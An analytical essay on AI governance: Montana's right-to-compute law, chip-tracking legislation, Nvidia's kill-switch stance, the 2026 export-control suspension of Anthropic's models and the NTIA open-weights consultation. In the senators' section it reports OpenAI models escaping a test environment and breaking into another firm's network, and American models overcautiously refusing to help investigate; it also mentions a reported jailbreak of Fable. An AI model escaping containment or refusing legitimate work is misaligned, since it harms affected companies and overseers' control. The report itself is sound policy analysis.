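Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Its sponsor, State Senator Zolnikov, had passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners two years earlier. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. It defines "computational resources" as any tool that facilitates any form of computation, which covers data centres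 and model weights.

The state can still restrict their lawful use, but only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts call this strict scrutiny, the hardest test they apply. The interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and no less restrictive measure could achieve it. The act gives a non-exhaustive list of four examples: requiring a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, dealing with fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centres.

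Suppose Montana required a permit for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The act counts permits as restrictions, so the state would have to pass the act's test. It could easily show that preventing an engineered pandemic is a compelling interest. Showing that models of that size add to the danger, and that requiring developers to test them would not be enough, would be harder. The state might well lose if it could offer only expert warnings, but it might win if tests showed that such models gave novices substantial help in making a pathogen. The right would be the same in both cases, so the outcome would depend largely on the evidence of danger, and uncertainty would count against the state. Supporters of licensing will find this unreasonable because the harm would be too severe to wait for a demonstration.

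The right applies only against state and local government, and the act does not override federal law, so it could not stop the Sanders–Casar licence, the FRONTIER Act or a federal rule on chips. It also doesn't restrain companies. The act leaves copyright and other intellectual-property law unchanged, so a software firm can still forbid customers from modifying a program, which is Stallman's original complaint.

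Early drafts of Montana's right-to-compute act required anyone using AI to run critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI system. The final act requires only a reasonable risk-management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the AI and which must take account of a recognised standard. A plan written under federal rules also meets the requirement. The duty covers AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act doesn't define "consequential decision". The dropped requirement would have given the operator the ability to shut the system down, so even someone who thinks no official should have that power could have supported it.

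The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, promoted a similar measure in New Hampshire. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* noted that the bill would make New Hampshire the second state with such a law, after Montana. Legislators instead sent the bill to "interim study," and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). As of late 2026, Montana appears to be the only state with such an act.

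### What the sponsors say it is for

Montana's legislators say in the act's preamble that computing brings economic growth, helps national security and keeps the United States ahead of its adversaries. They add that governments are proposing far-reaching restrictions, some of which may infringe constitutional rights. ALEC Action gives similar reasons in its letter, warning that new AI laws endanger expression and property and give an advantage to China and the United Arab Emirates.

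The reasons about growth and security would no longer apply if a restriction were certain to do no harm. The constitutional reason would still apply, because even a well-judged restriction limits what people may do with their property. It would also apply if the procedures were fair, since the right holds against laws that a legislature has passed openly and that people can challenge in court. It is a rights claim, though a weaker one than Justice Douglas's. A legislator could consistently vote for the act and later vote for a permit requirement on the most dangerous models. The act's preamble acknowledges that industry leaders think some uses of powerful computing may put public health and safety at high risk.

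ALEC says the law's main effect is procedural, in that it "flips the burden of proof" to the government, which must justify new restrictions before they take effect. Montana's text doesn't go that far, because it sets up no advance review. Somebody would probably have to sue before the state had to justify a restriction. A person can want the government to bear the burden of proof without believing in any right to compute, because they expect legislators to regulate too readily.

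### The free-market case against a licence

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group founded by the Koch brothers, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* in the week of Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. Its claim about liberty takes up part of one sentence, which calls a licence for AI or social media "a backhanded attempt to license speech". This is a rights claim if licensing speech is wrong even when the licensing office approves everyone.

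The group then turns to how officials would use a licensing power, which it calls "an incredible tool" for making companies comply with the government's wishes. It asks whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a licence for its chatbot, and thinks the government's recent record gives reason to doubt it. This is an objection to predicted abuse, because the doubt would go away if the licensing office were certain to ignore politics.

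In this argument, the "moat" in the title could form without corrupt or captured officials, because even honest ones would impose compliance costs that OpenAI could pay and a small rival might not. The group expects that if the law exempted small firms, some would stay small to keep the exemption. This objection is a prediction of harm, and its strength depends on whom the licence covers. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add less than 4 percent to the cost of the $140 million training run in the earlier example, but it would ruin a start-up that had spent $100,000 adapting someone else's model.

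Americans for Prosperity would rather rely on existing law. Four federal bodies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had recently promised to enforce their rules against AI companies, and the group was content with that. It therefore accepts that officials may punish AI companies, but objects to requiring the companies to get permission first. It does not discuss harms for which punishment would come too late.

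### Finding out where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025, concerns chip smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers buy them through other countries. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would require exported chips to have a "security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. As introduced, the bill gave the department 180 days to require location checks, according to Legis1. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and a wider choice of methods. These include periodic inspections as well as location signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips.

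A location signal works by timing. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key, so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, then

distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 500 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The check gives only a rough position and cannot disable the chip.

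### Nvidia and the parking brake

In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement against "built-in controls that can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI). Most of the statement is about security. Nvidia argues that hackers and hostile states will try to use any kill switch that officials can use, and that a single flaw could disable chips in hospitals and air-traffic systems. Nvidia also expects kill switches to "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

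Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the American government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws in it, and Nvidia adds that the "mere existence" of the government's access undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, however, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, because the chip checked the data needed for that access with only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. This is good evidence that people can evade built-in controls, but weaker evidence that outsiders can take them over.

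Both of Nvidia's main arguments are predictions of harm. The security argument would fail if only a careful official could ever operate the switch. Nvidia also objects that customers would lose confidence, but they might not if they were sure of good treatment. That makes this objection different from Pettit's complaint about a power that nobody uses, although the phrase "mere existence" sounds similar.

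Nvidia's statement goes further when it likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that you shouldn't be driving. A driver could resent this even if the dealer never touched the brake, much as Pettit objects to the doorkeeper. Nvidia does not say whether published rules and an appeal would make the switch acceptable, so the comparison could express either an objection to arbitrary power or a claim about ownership rights. Nvidia gives the comparison one sentence before returning to economic and security damage. By Nvidia's own standard of knowledge and consent, a switch that customers had agreed to might be acceptable, but Buterin's hardware pause would not be unless buyers could refuse it.

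The company also had sales to protect. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips, made for sale in China, could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia published its statement days later in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted. A customer who believed the chips had a hidden switch would have good reason to buy elsewhere, so Nvidia is well informed about lost trust but not neutral on the subject.

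### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say they are not asking for a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that location signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It also expects the signals to increase exports, because officials could approve more sales if they could tell which chips had moved. Without the signals, it argues, the Commerce Department must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling.

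This answers the security argument well, because a hacker who broke into a location system might learn where chips are or fake their position but could not switch them off. It is a less complete answer to people who fear that further controls will follow. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial supporting the bill, notes that the Commerce Department would also have to study additional methods, and one of these could be a remote shut-off. The fear of a shut-off is a prediction, since nobody has that power yet. It also mostly concerns foreign buyers, since the bill covers exported chips. They cannot vote in American elections, but they already need American officials' permission to buy.

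Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that regularly scheduled inspections give smugglers time to move chips, and that a year is too long to wait. Location signals also cannot show who is using a chip, so one rented by a Chinese company in Malaysia would pass every check.

### From "infeasible" to compulsory

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia had already announced a tool in December 2025 that lets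 customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

By early December 2026, Nvidia planned to make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). This is consistent with the 2025 statement, which attacked secret and remote shut-offs, but it suggests that Nvidia does not object in principle to knowing where its chips are. A customer who must accept tracking to get the chips has given only limited consent, and Nvidia now holds the information.

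Evidence of smuggling had grown in the meantime. The House committee approved the bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

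That day the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) expected all three to pass by the end of the year. On 16 November the Trump administration had barred China from remotely renting large quantities of the chips it is not allowed to buy, and had required licences for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

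## Critics of the unpublished licensing system of 2026

The US government has long required licences to export advanced chips. In June 2026 the Trump administration extended the requirement to two AI models, ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing. Critics on the left and the right called what followed de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like a licence but has no licensing statute. Most of them think officials should be able to stop a dangerous model, but object to officials doing so under unpublished rules.

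### From a voluntary order to export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decided which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners got it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get access next. All of this was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

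The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises. Other clauses preserve departments' existing powers and prevent anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law without breaching the order, and a developer who felt misled could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, on 9 June. The Miami Herald cited someone close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable and approved the release. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as News Times (2026) reported. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.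 The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic reported that officials had given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and clear.

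The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had apparently never used before. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Neither ground is secure. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 statute (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

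Anthropic complied and negotiated. The department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos partly returned, but only to around 20 partners, and the government approved each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the launch at the government's request. It hoped the arrangement would not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems, which is an objection to predicted harms. The administration cleared a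 broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI was free to refuse. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, so its cooperation began before the action against Anthropic. But Axios reported that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions, and by 26 June it had seen a competitor lose two models in one evening. OpenAI said it agreed because doing so offered the strongest path to a wider release.

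A source familiar with the later framework said it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Justice Brennan had a similar worry about Lakewood's newspaper boxes, but here the government had already shown AI companies what a refusal looked like.

### A framework for the companies in the room

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework required by the June order was complete, but it would not disclose the contents. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that staff went over it the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

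What the public knows comes mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would take part in a 30-day review, during which the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. The system therefore does not apply to publishers of open weights, although nothing made public would prevent officials from changing that.

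Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish it (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement over the documents in September. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

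### A legitimate action and an objectionable power

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made a detailed case against the system in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The President now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. He still objects to "this president, or any president" having sole control over releases.

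The reference to "any president" suggests that he objects to the office having this power, whoever holds it. On that reading, his objection would stand even if officials were certain to use the power well. The concession about Mythos does not settle the question, because someone can think one decision defensible and expect the next to be corrupt.

Public rules and a right of appeal would remove the objection. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at this. He therefore objects to arbitrary power. Such a law would not satisfy Stallman or Justice Douglas.

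Most of the detail in Conner's critique, however, is about how the administration could abuse the system. It could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the President's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. Conner supports these predictions by citing the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic and the President's record of targeting opponents, and concludes that "the potential for abuse is too great". These objections would not apply if officials were certain to be fair.

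Conner writes that no president, "even one like Donald Trump", should hold sole power over such tools, and then mentions accusations of corruption. Someone making Pettit's argument would say "even an honest president". Conner seems to hold the principle, but he illustrates it with a bad ruler.

The example of the party committees also shows why secrecy matters to both kinds of objection. The records that the government withheld in October included 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. There is no evidence that officials have favoured one party. But a company left off the list has nothing to appeal against, and outsiders cannot check whether the predicted favouritism has occurred.

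### The senators' different reason for the same remedy

Five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a statutory framework (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network, and the senators wrote that Washington "cannot be passive". They also asked nine questions, including what standards officials apply, which laws they rely on, and how a company can get notice, offer technical evidence and appeal. One question was about changes to models that officials request informally while the developer faces a possible export control.

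Like Conner, the senators allow that the June action may have responded to a real danger. They add that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" when the process is opaque or unpredictable. They predict that if a leading model can disappear overnight, businesses and allies will plan around the risk, and some will choose Chinese models. This predicted harm is their main reason for wanting public rules, and a secret process would cause less of it if everyone trusted the process to be steady. The senators also insist that officials keep Congress informed when using powers it delegated, a demand that would hold regardless of the effects.

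Their evidence for the prediction is thin. They note that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, which shows at most what investors expected. They also report that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, because American models refused to help. Overcautious safeguards would explain the refusals, and a company might adopt such safeguards without pressure from Washington.

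Protect Democracy mixes its reasons in much the same way as Conner. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, calls for rigorous testing of frontier models and complains that the executive set up the process without legislation. He then cites past retaliation, which the Supreme Court did not need as evidence in *Lakewood*, to argue that the administration has not earned the public's "blind trust".

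In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October 2026), Conner listed questions that were still unanswered: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The leaks partly answer the first, but a developer can hardly contest a definition it knows only from the news. The third matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and a ban on sharing would rule out such help.

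### The government's case for speed and secrecy

Lutnick's letter warned that a foreign adversary's military could use the models. If officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, consultation would have given attackers more time, and explaining the method in public would have taught it to others. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

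This is a good argument for acting first, but it does not show that officials had to act without rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could also take effect at once, and the official would have to justify it afterwards. Critics should admit that this procedure might have done little for Anthropic, because a hearing could take up to 40 days and the controls lasted 18. But Anthropic would have known in advance what officials had to prove, and could have negotiated with that in mind.

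A similar argument supports keeping the test of hacking ability secret. A published threshold could let a developer tune a model to score just below it, and the test itself might reveal methods of attack. The order classifies this test, but not the voluntary framework. When asked about the framework in August, a White House official replied that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

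In October the government gave more formal grounds for withholding the framework. One was the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, so the government's position seems to have hardened since the official's remark. It also cited the confidentiality of presidential deliberations and a law on sharing information about cyber threats. For the messages about trusted partners it cited commercial secrecy, because the names came from AI companies' customer lists.

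Some of these grounds for secrecy are plausible for some of the records. A company may not want rivals to see its customers, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be of interest to spies. The grounds are much less convincing for keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish who decides, by when and on what grounds, just as an examining board publishes the pass mark, the marking rules and how to appeal while keeping the questions secret. The senators offered to accept a classified annex for the rest.

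### Would they have objected under a president they trusted?

The best evidence that some critics would have objected less comes from the Center for American Progress. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp et al., 2024), published when Joe Biden was president, surveyed powers that the White House could use on AI without a new law, including the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers. Conner and five co-authors wrote that agencies "cannot and should not wait to utilize existing authorities". Two years later, Conner objected that a president had used existing authorities without waiting for Congress.

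The two positions are compatible. The earlier paper offered a list of options for discussion, warned that each needed further vetting, and proposed carrying out many of them through published guidance and regulations. Someone who dislikes arbitrary power can support a president who issues public rules under an old statute and oppose one who sends a private letter. But the earlier paper showed little of the 2026 article's alarm about presidential power, probably in part because of who was president.

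In January 2024, conservative activists, Republican lawmakers and technology lobbyists were attacking Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make companies report on large training runs, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* criticized Biden for bypassing Congress, as Conner would later criticize Trump. Biden's order was public and required only reports, so anyone who objected to it for bypassing Congress should have found the June letter far worse.

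Some on the right objected even under a president of their own side. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned against holding models "hostage for political concessions". These critics had less partisan reason to complain, so their complaints are better evidence of a principled objection, though free-market groups also expect regulation to do harm whoever runs it.

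A closer comparison would involve the same power under a different president, and one case comes near. In August 2022, Biden's Commerce Department told Nvidia, with immediate effect and no public notice, that it needed licences to sell its best AI chips to China. A critic of the 2026 letter who accepted that requirement would need to explain the difference. They could reasonably answer that the 2022 restriction did not apply to American customers and that the department published general rules within about six weeks. If their only answer was that Biden's officials were competent and honest, their objection to the 2026 letter would rest on a prediction of abuse.

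Democrats' future behaviour will be more informative, because they now give up nothing by demanding limits on a Republican president. They take control of Congress in January 2027 and could write Conner's safeguards into a bill. Limits that expired with Trump's term in January 2029 would suggest distrust of one man. It would be much harder to attribute the sponsors' objection to partisanship if they made the limits permanent and defended them when a Democratic president wanted to withdraw a model quickly and explain later.

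## How often consultation comments object to power as such

The critics quoted so far write essays, sign open letters or go to court, so they may not be typical of the people who oppose controls on AI. A public consultation reaches a wider range of opponents. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, held one on open-weight models in early 2024, as President Biden's executive order had required, and received 332 comments. In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, Dean Ball, a technology-policy writer, used AI models to estimate how many of the comments supported open models. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, worked out who had sent them. Neither sorted the objections by whether they would still apply if officials were certain to use their power well, so neither shows how common objections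 to power as such are. The agency's questions, the comments and research on how people write to regulators give part of the answer.

### What the agency asked

*Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's request for comment dated 20 February 2024, contains nine main questions, or 52 with sub-questions, by Aaronson's count. Seven of the nine concern risks, benefits or both. NTIA asked commenters to compare the risks of publishing weights with the risks of keeping them private, to list the benefits of open models, and to suggest ways to "manage the risks and maximize the benefits". Of the other two questions, one is about how to define "open" and the other is about legal and business effects.

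Questions like these will mostly draw predictions. Someone who thinks that nobody should have the power to stop publication has no obvious place to say so under "How do the risks compare?" The agency's introduction also turned one complaint about power into a prediction, describing the concentration of access in a few organisations as a risk because it could hinder innovation. A reader who would object to that concentration even if innovation flourished would have had to correct the premise before answering.

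The agency left some room for objections to power as such. It asked what role, "if any", the government should have in supporting or restricting the availability of weights, so a commenter could answer "none". It also asked who should set safety standards for sites that host models, and whether particular people should be denied access to them, and it invited comments on matters it had not raised. But in most of these questions, the agency assumed that somebody would hold a power and asked who it should be.

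Experienced commenters answer the question an agency asks, in the terms its officials have just used. On 21 March, six days before the deadline, Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, said in a speech about the consultation that the agency had already learned to focus on marginal risk, the extra risk that an open-weight model adds beyond closed models and public information. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, quoted the speech and praised the agency for this focus. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a consumer-rights group, headed two of their main sections "Marginal risks" and "Unique benefits", with the agency's question numbers beside them.

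This makes a low count of principled objections hard to interpret. If a reader found such an objection in 10 percent of the comments, the comments alone would not show whether 10 percent of commenters held one and all of them wrote it down, or 40 percent held one and only a quarter of those thought it worth mentioning to an agency that had asked about something else.

The agency reported to the President in July 2024. It advised against restricting the weights of the models then available, and recommended that the government gather evidence about marginal risk and be ready to act if the evidence changed. According to Aaronson, the agency credited open models with bringing more participants into AI research, increasing competition and letting people use a model without handing their data to a third party. Supporters of open weights got most of what they wanted, but the agency based its advice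 on the evidence so far. It did not agree with commenters who thought the government should have no power to restrict weights. Nvidia and its co-signatories took a similar position to the agency's in July 2026, when they asked for restrictions to wait until someone had demonstrated a harm.

### Who was for and who wrote in

For the Hyperdimensional post, Ball put all 332 comments, more than half a million words, into a single prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He also gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in instalments about the length of a novel. Both models estimated that roughly 80 percent of the comments were broadly in favour of open models. Ball's own impression was nearer to 70 percent, and he suspected that ambiguous comments explained the gap, but he did not have time to check the models' figures by hand. He had also submitted a comment himself, in favour of open models.

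Many of the "broadly in favour" supporters Ball describes would have kept the most capable models closed at first and released them or similar ones openly after a delay. Almost everyone accepted that open models carry risks. Nearly all the organisations that wanted a ban or severe restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety. Supporters of open models wrote about science, business, competition, transparency, safety and freedom of speech. Of these, only freedom of speech looks like a rights claim, and people often defend free speech by pointing to its effects. Ball gives no figure for how many supporters raised it.

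In his own post, Ball objects both to government power as such and to its predicted abuse, which a tally of supporters and opponents would not show. He argues that a ban on open models would take "a staggering level of government control over human beings' use of computers". This complaint is about the amount of control, not its misuse, so it would probably stand even if officials behaved perfectly. Ball then says that people who want such a ban bear a high burden of proof, so he thinks strong enough evidence could outweigh the objection. His predicted-abuse objection comes earlier in the post, where he predicts that AI companies would capture the regulator proposed in California's SB 1047 because their fees and fines would pay its staff.

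Aaronson focused more on the process than on the arguments. She removed duplicates, which left 326 distinct comments, and sorted the senders by how they described themselves. Individuals sent 241 comments, or 74 percent. Firms sent 30, think tanks and research groups 25, non-profits 17, trade associations nine, and others four. She then judged the consultation against a scale used by public participation practitioners, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. She concluded that the agency had informed and consulted its usual constituents and had done little more.

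Most commenters who identified themselves had a direct stake in the subject, such as engineers, artists or employees of AI companies. Very few wrote as ordinary consumers. Aaronson thinks this is typical of consultations, but she found little sign that the agency had tried to reach anyone else. Davidson had promoted the consultation in speeches to two Washington policy organisations. The comment period lasted about a month, and most people answered only one or two of the 52 questions. A few sent tweets or artwork. The report barely referred to the comments. When Aaronson tried to ask the agency why, officials agreed to an interview but then cancelled it.

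A third of the individuals, 81 people, left out their names, and many of them strongly supported open systems. Aaronson doesn't guess why they did so. Some may have feared the government or an employer, which would be relevant here, but others may have wanted to keep their names off a public website.

A survey that Aaronson cites suggests that supporters of open models were much more likely than other people to submit comments. YouGov ran it in 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, and asked 1,128 people whether powerful AI models should be open source. 23 percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 30 percent did not know. The question mentioned biological weapons, which probably raised the share who said no, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference from Ball's 70 or 80 percent.

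The survey question is no better for measuring whether people object to power as such. Respondents read that supporters of open models wanted AI's "power and benefits" to reach the masses instead of staying with a few companies. Someone who agreed might have cared about the power, the benefits or both.

### Three comments, reason by reason

Three comments from supporters of open models illustrate the results of asking the two questions, about good use and about public rules. They are not an estimate of how often comments object to power as such. All three come from organisations, whereas three-quarters of the commenters were individuals.

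Trivedi and Meysenburg argue that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, comparing the two for each of five American policy goals, from cybersecurity to community control. They concede that people use open image models to produce sexual images of children, that this is a serious harm, and that nobody has a decisive solution. They object to compute thresholds because a malicious developer could stay just below one. These arguments all depend on factual claims and would change if the facts did.

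Trivedi and Meysenburg do write about power, but mostly the power of companies. They worry that closed models reflect "existing concentrations of power in the hands of a few leading companies" and would extend the dominance of large technology firms into a new period. This worry is partly a forecast. The most principled line in their comment comes from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who wrote in 1999 about keeping part of the internet as a commons that nobody owns: "There is a value in preserving that space, regardless of efficiency." But Lessig was objecting to private ownership of everything, and a licensing office is not a private owner. Trivedi and Meysenburg also turn to practical benefits in the next paragraph, where they write that the commons helps to explain the "vast potential" of open AI models.

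A less prominent passage in Trivedi and Meysenburg's comment comes closer to Pettit's view. They argue that people need to be able to contest decisions that AI systems make about them, and that they often can't without seeing the system's methods, code or data. Someone who can't contest a decision is subject to unchecked power even when the decision is correct. This is an objection to arbitrary power, but it gives no reason to oppose licensing, because a licence could require the developer to disclose the information a person needs for an appeal. Trivedi and Meysenburg themselves want common rules on transparency and accountability for all foundation models, open or closed.

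Garcia and colleagues cite similar benefits. They argue that open models let small firms compete without paying for the most expensive stage of training, and let outsiders test a system for bias and security faults. Their precedent is a 1956 legal settlement that made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents free of charge. Young companies built new products on those patents. The argument is a prediction from history, and better evidence about how AI markets work could weaken it.

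Garcia and colleagues' strongest statement about power is also a quotation, from the writer Cory Doctorow. He argues that nobody can build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. The nearest thing is a computer with spyware, on which "remote parties set policies" without the user's knowledge and over the owner's objection. An owner could resent this even if the remote parties were wise, just as Nvidia's imagined driver could resent the dealer's remote parking brake. Garcia and colleagues use the passage to support a forecast that very strict requirements would create new problems for privacy, free speech and innovation, though on its own it could be a rights claim.

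The proposals from Garcia and colleagues confirm that they do not object to official power as such. They would like a central AI regulator to work alongside the agencies that already cover particular industries. They also suggest a certification scheme for open models. Developers whose models passed tests before release would be covered by the lenient liability rules that apply to ordinary software, while those who skipped the tests would have to pay for any reasonably foreseeable harm, even if nobody had been careless. Developers could publish without a certificate, but a volunteer who could not afford the risk of a lawsuit would have little choice but to get one, and somebody would have to decide what counted as a pass. Stallman could hardly accept this. Garcia and colleagues know his position, since they explain how "free" software differs from "open source", though they don't take a side.

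The model-sharing site Hugging Face gave almost entirely practical answers to the agency's questions about definitions and risks. It argues that access should go to the people best placed to find faults in a model, that open weights usually carry risks similar to other software's, and that hostile states would rather build their own systems. It mentions full control over a model as one of several advantages of running it on your own machine, alongside privacy.

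Hugging Face also recommends gating, in which an organisation, preferably an independent one, shares a model's weights only for well-justified research projects. An opponent of all gatekeepers would not have recommended this, because it makes a private organisation the gatekeeper. Hugging Face already acts as a gatekeeper itself by removing models that break its content policy.

| Comment | Main argument | Strongest statement about power | Result |
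|---|---|---|---|
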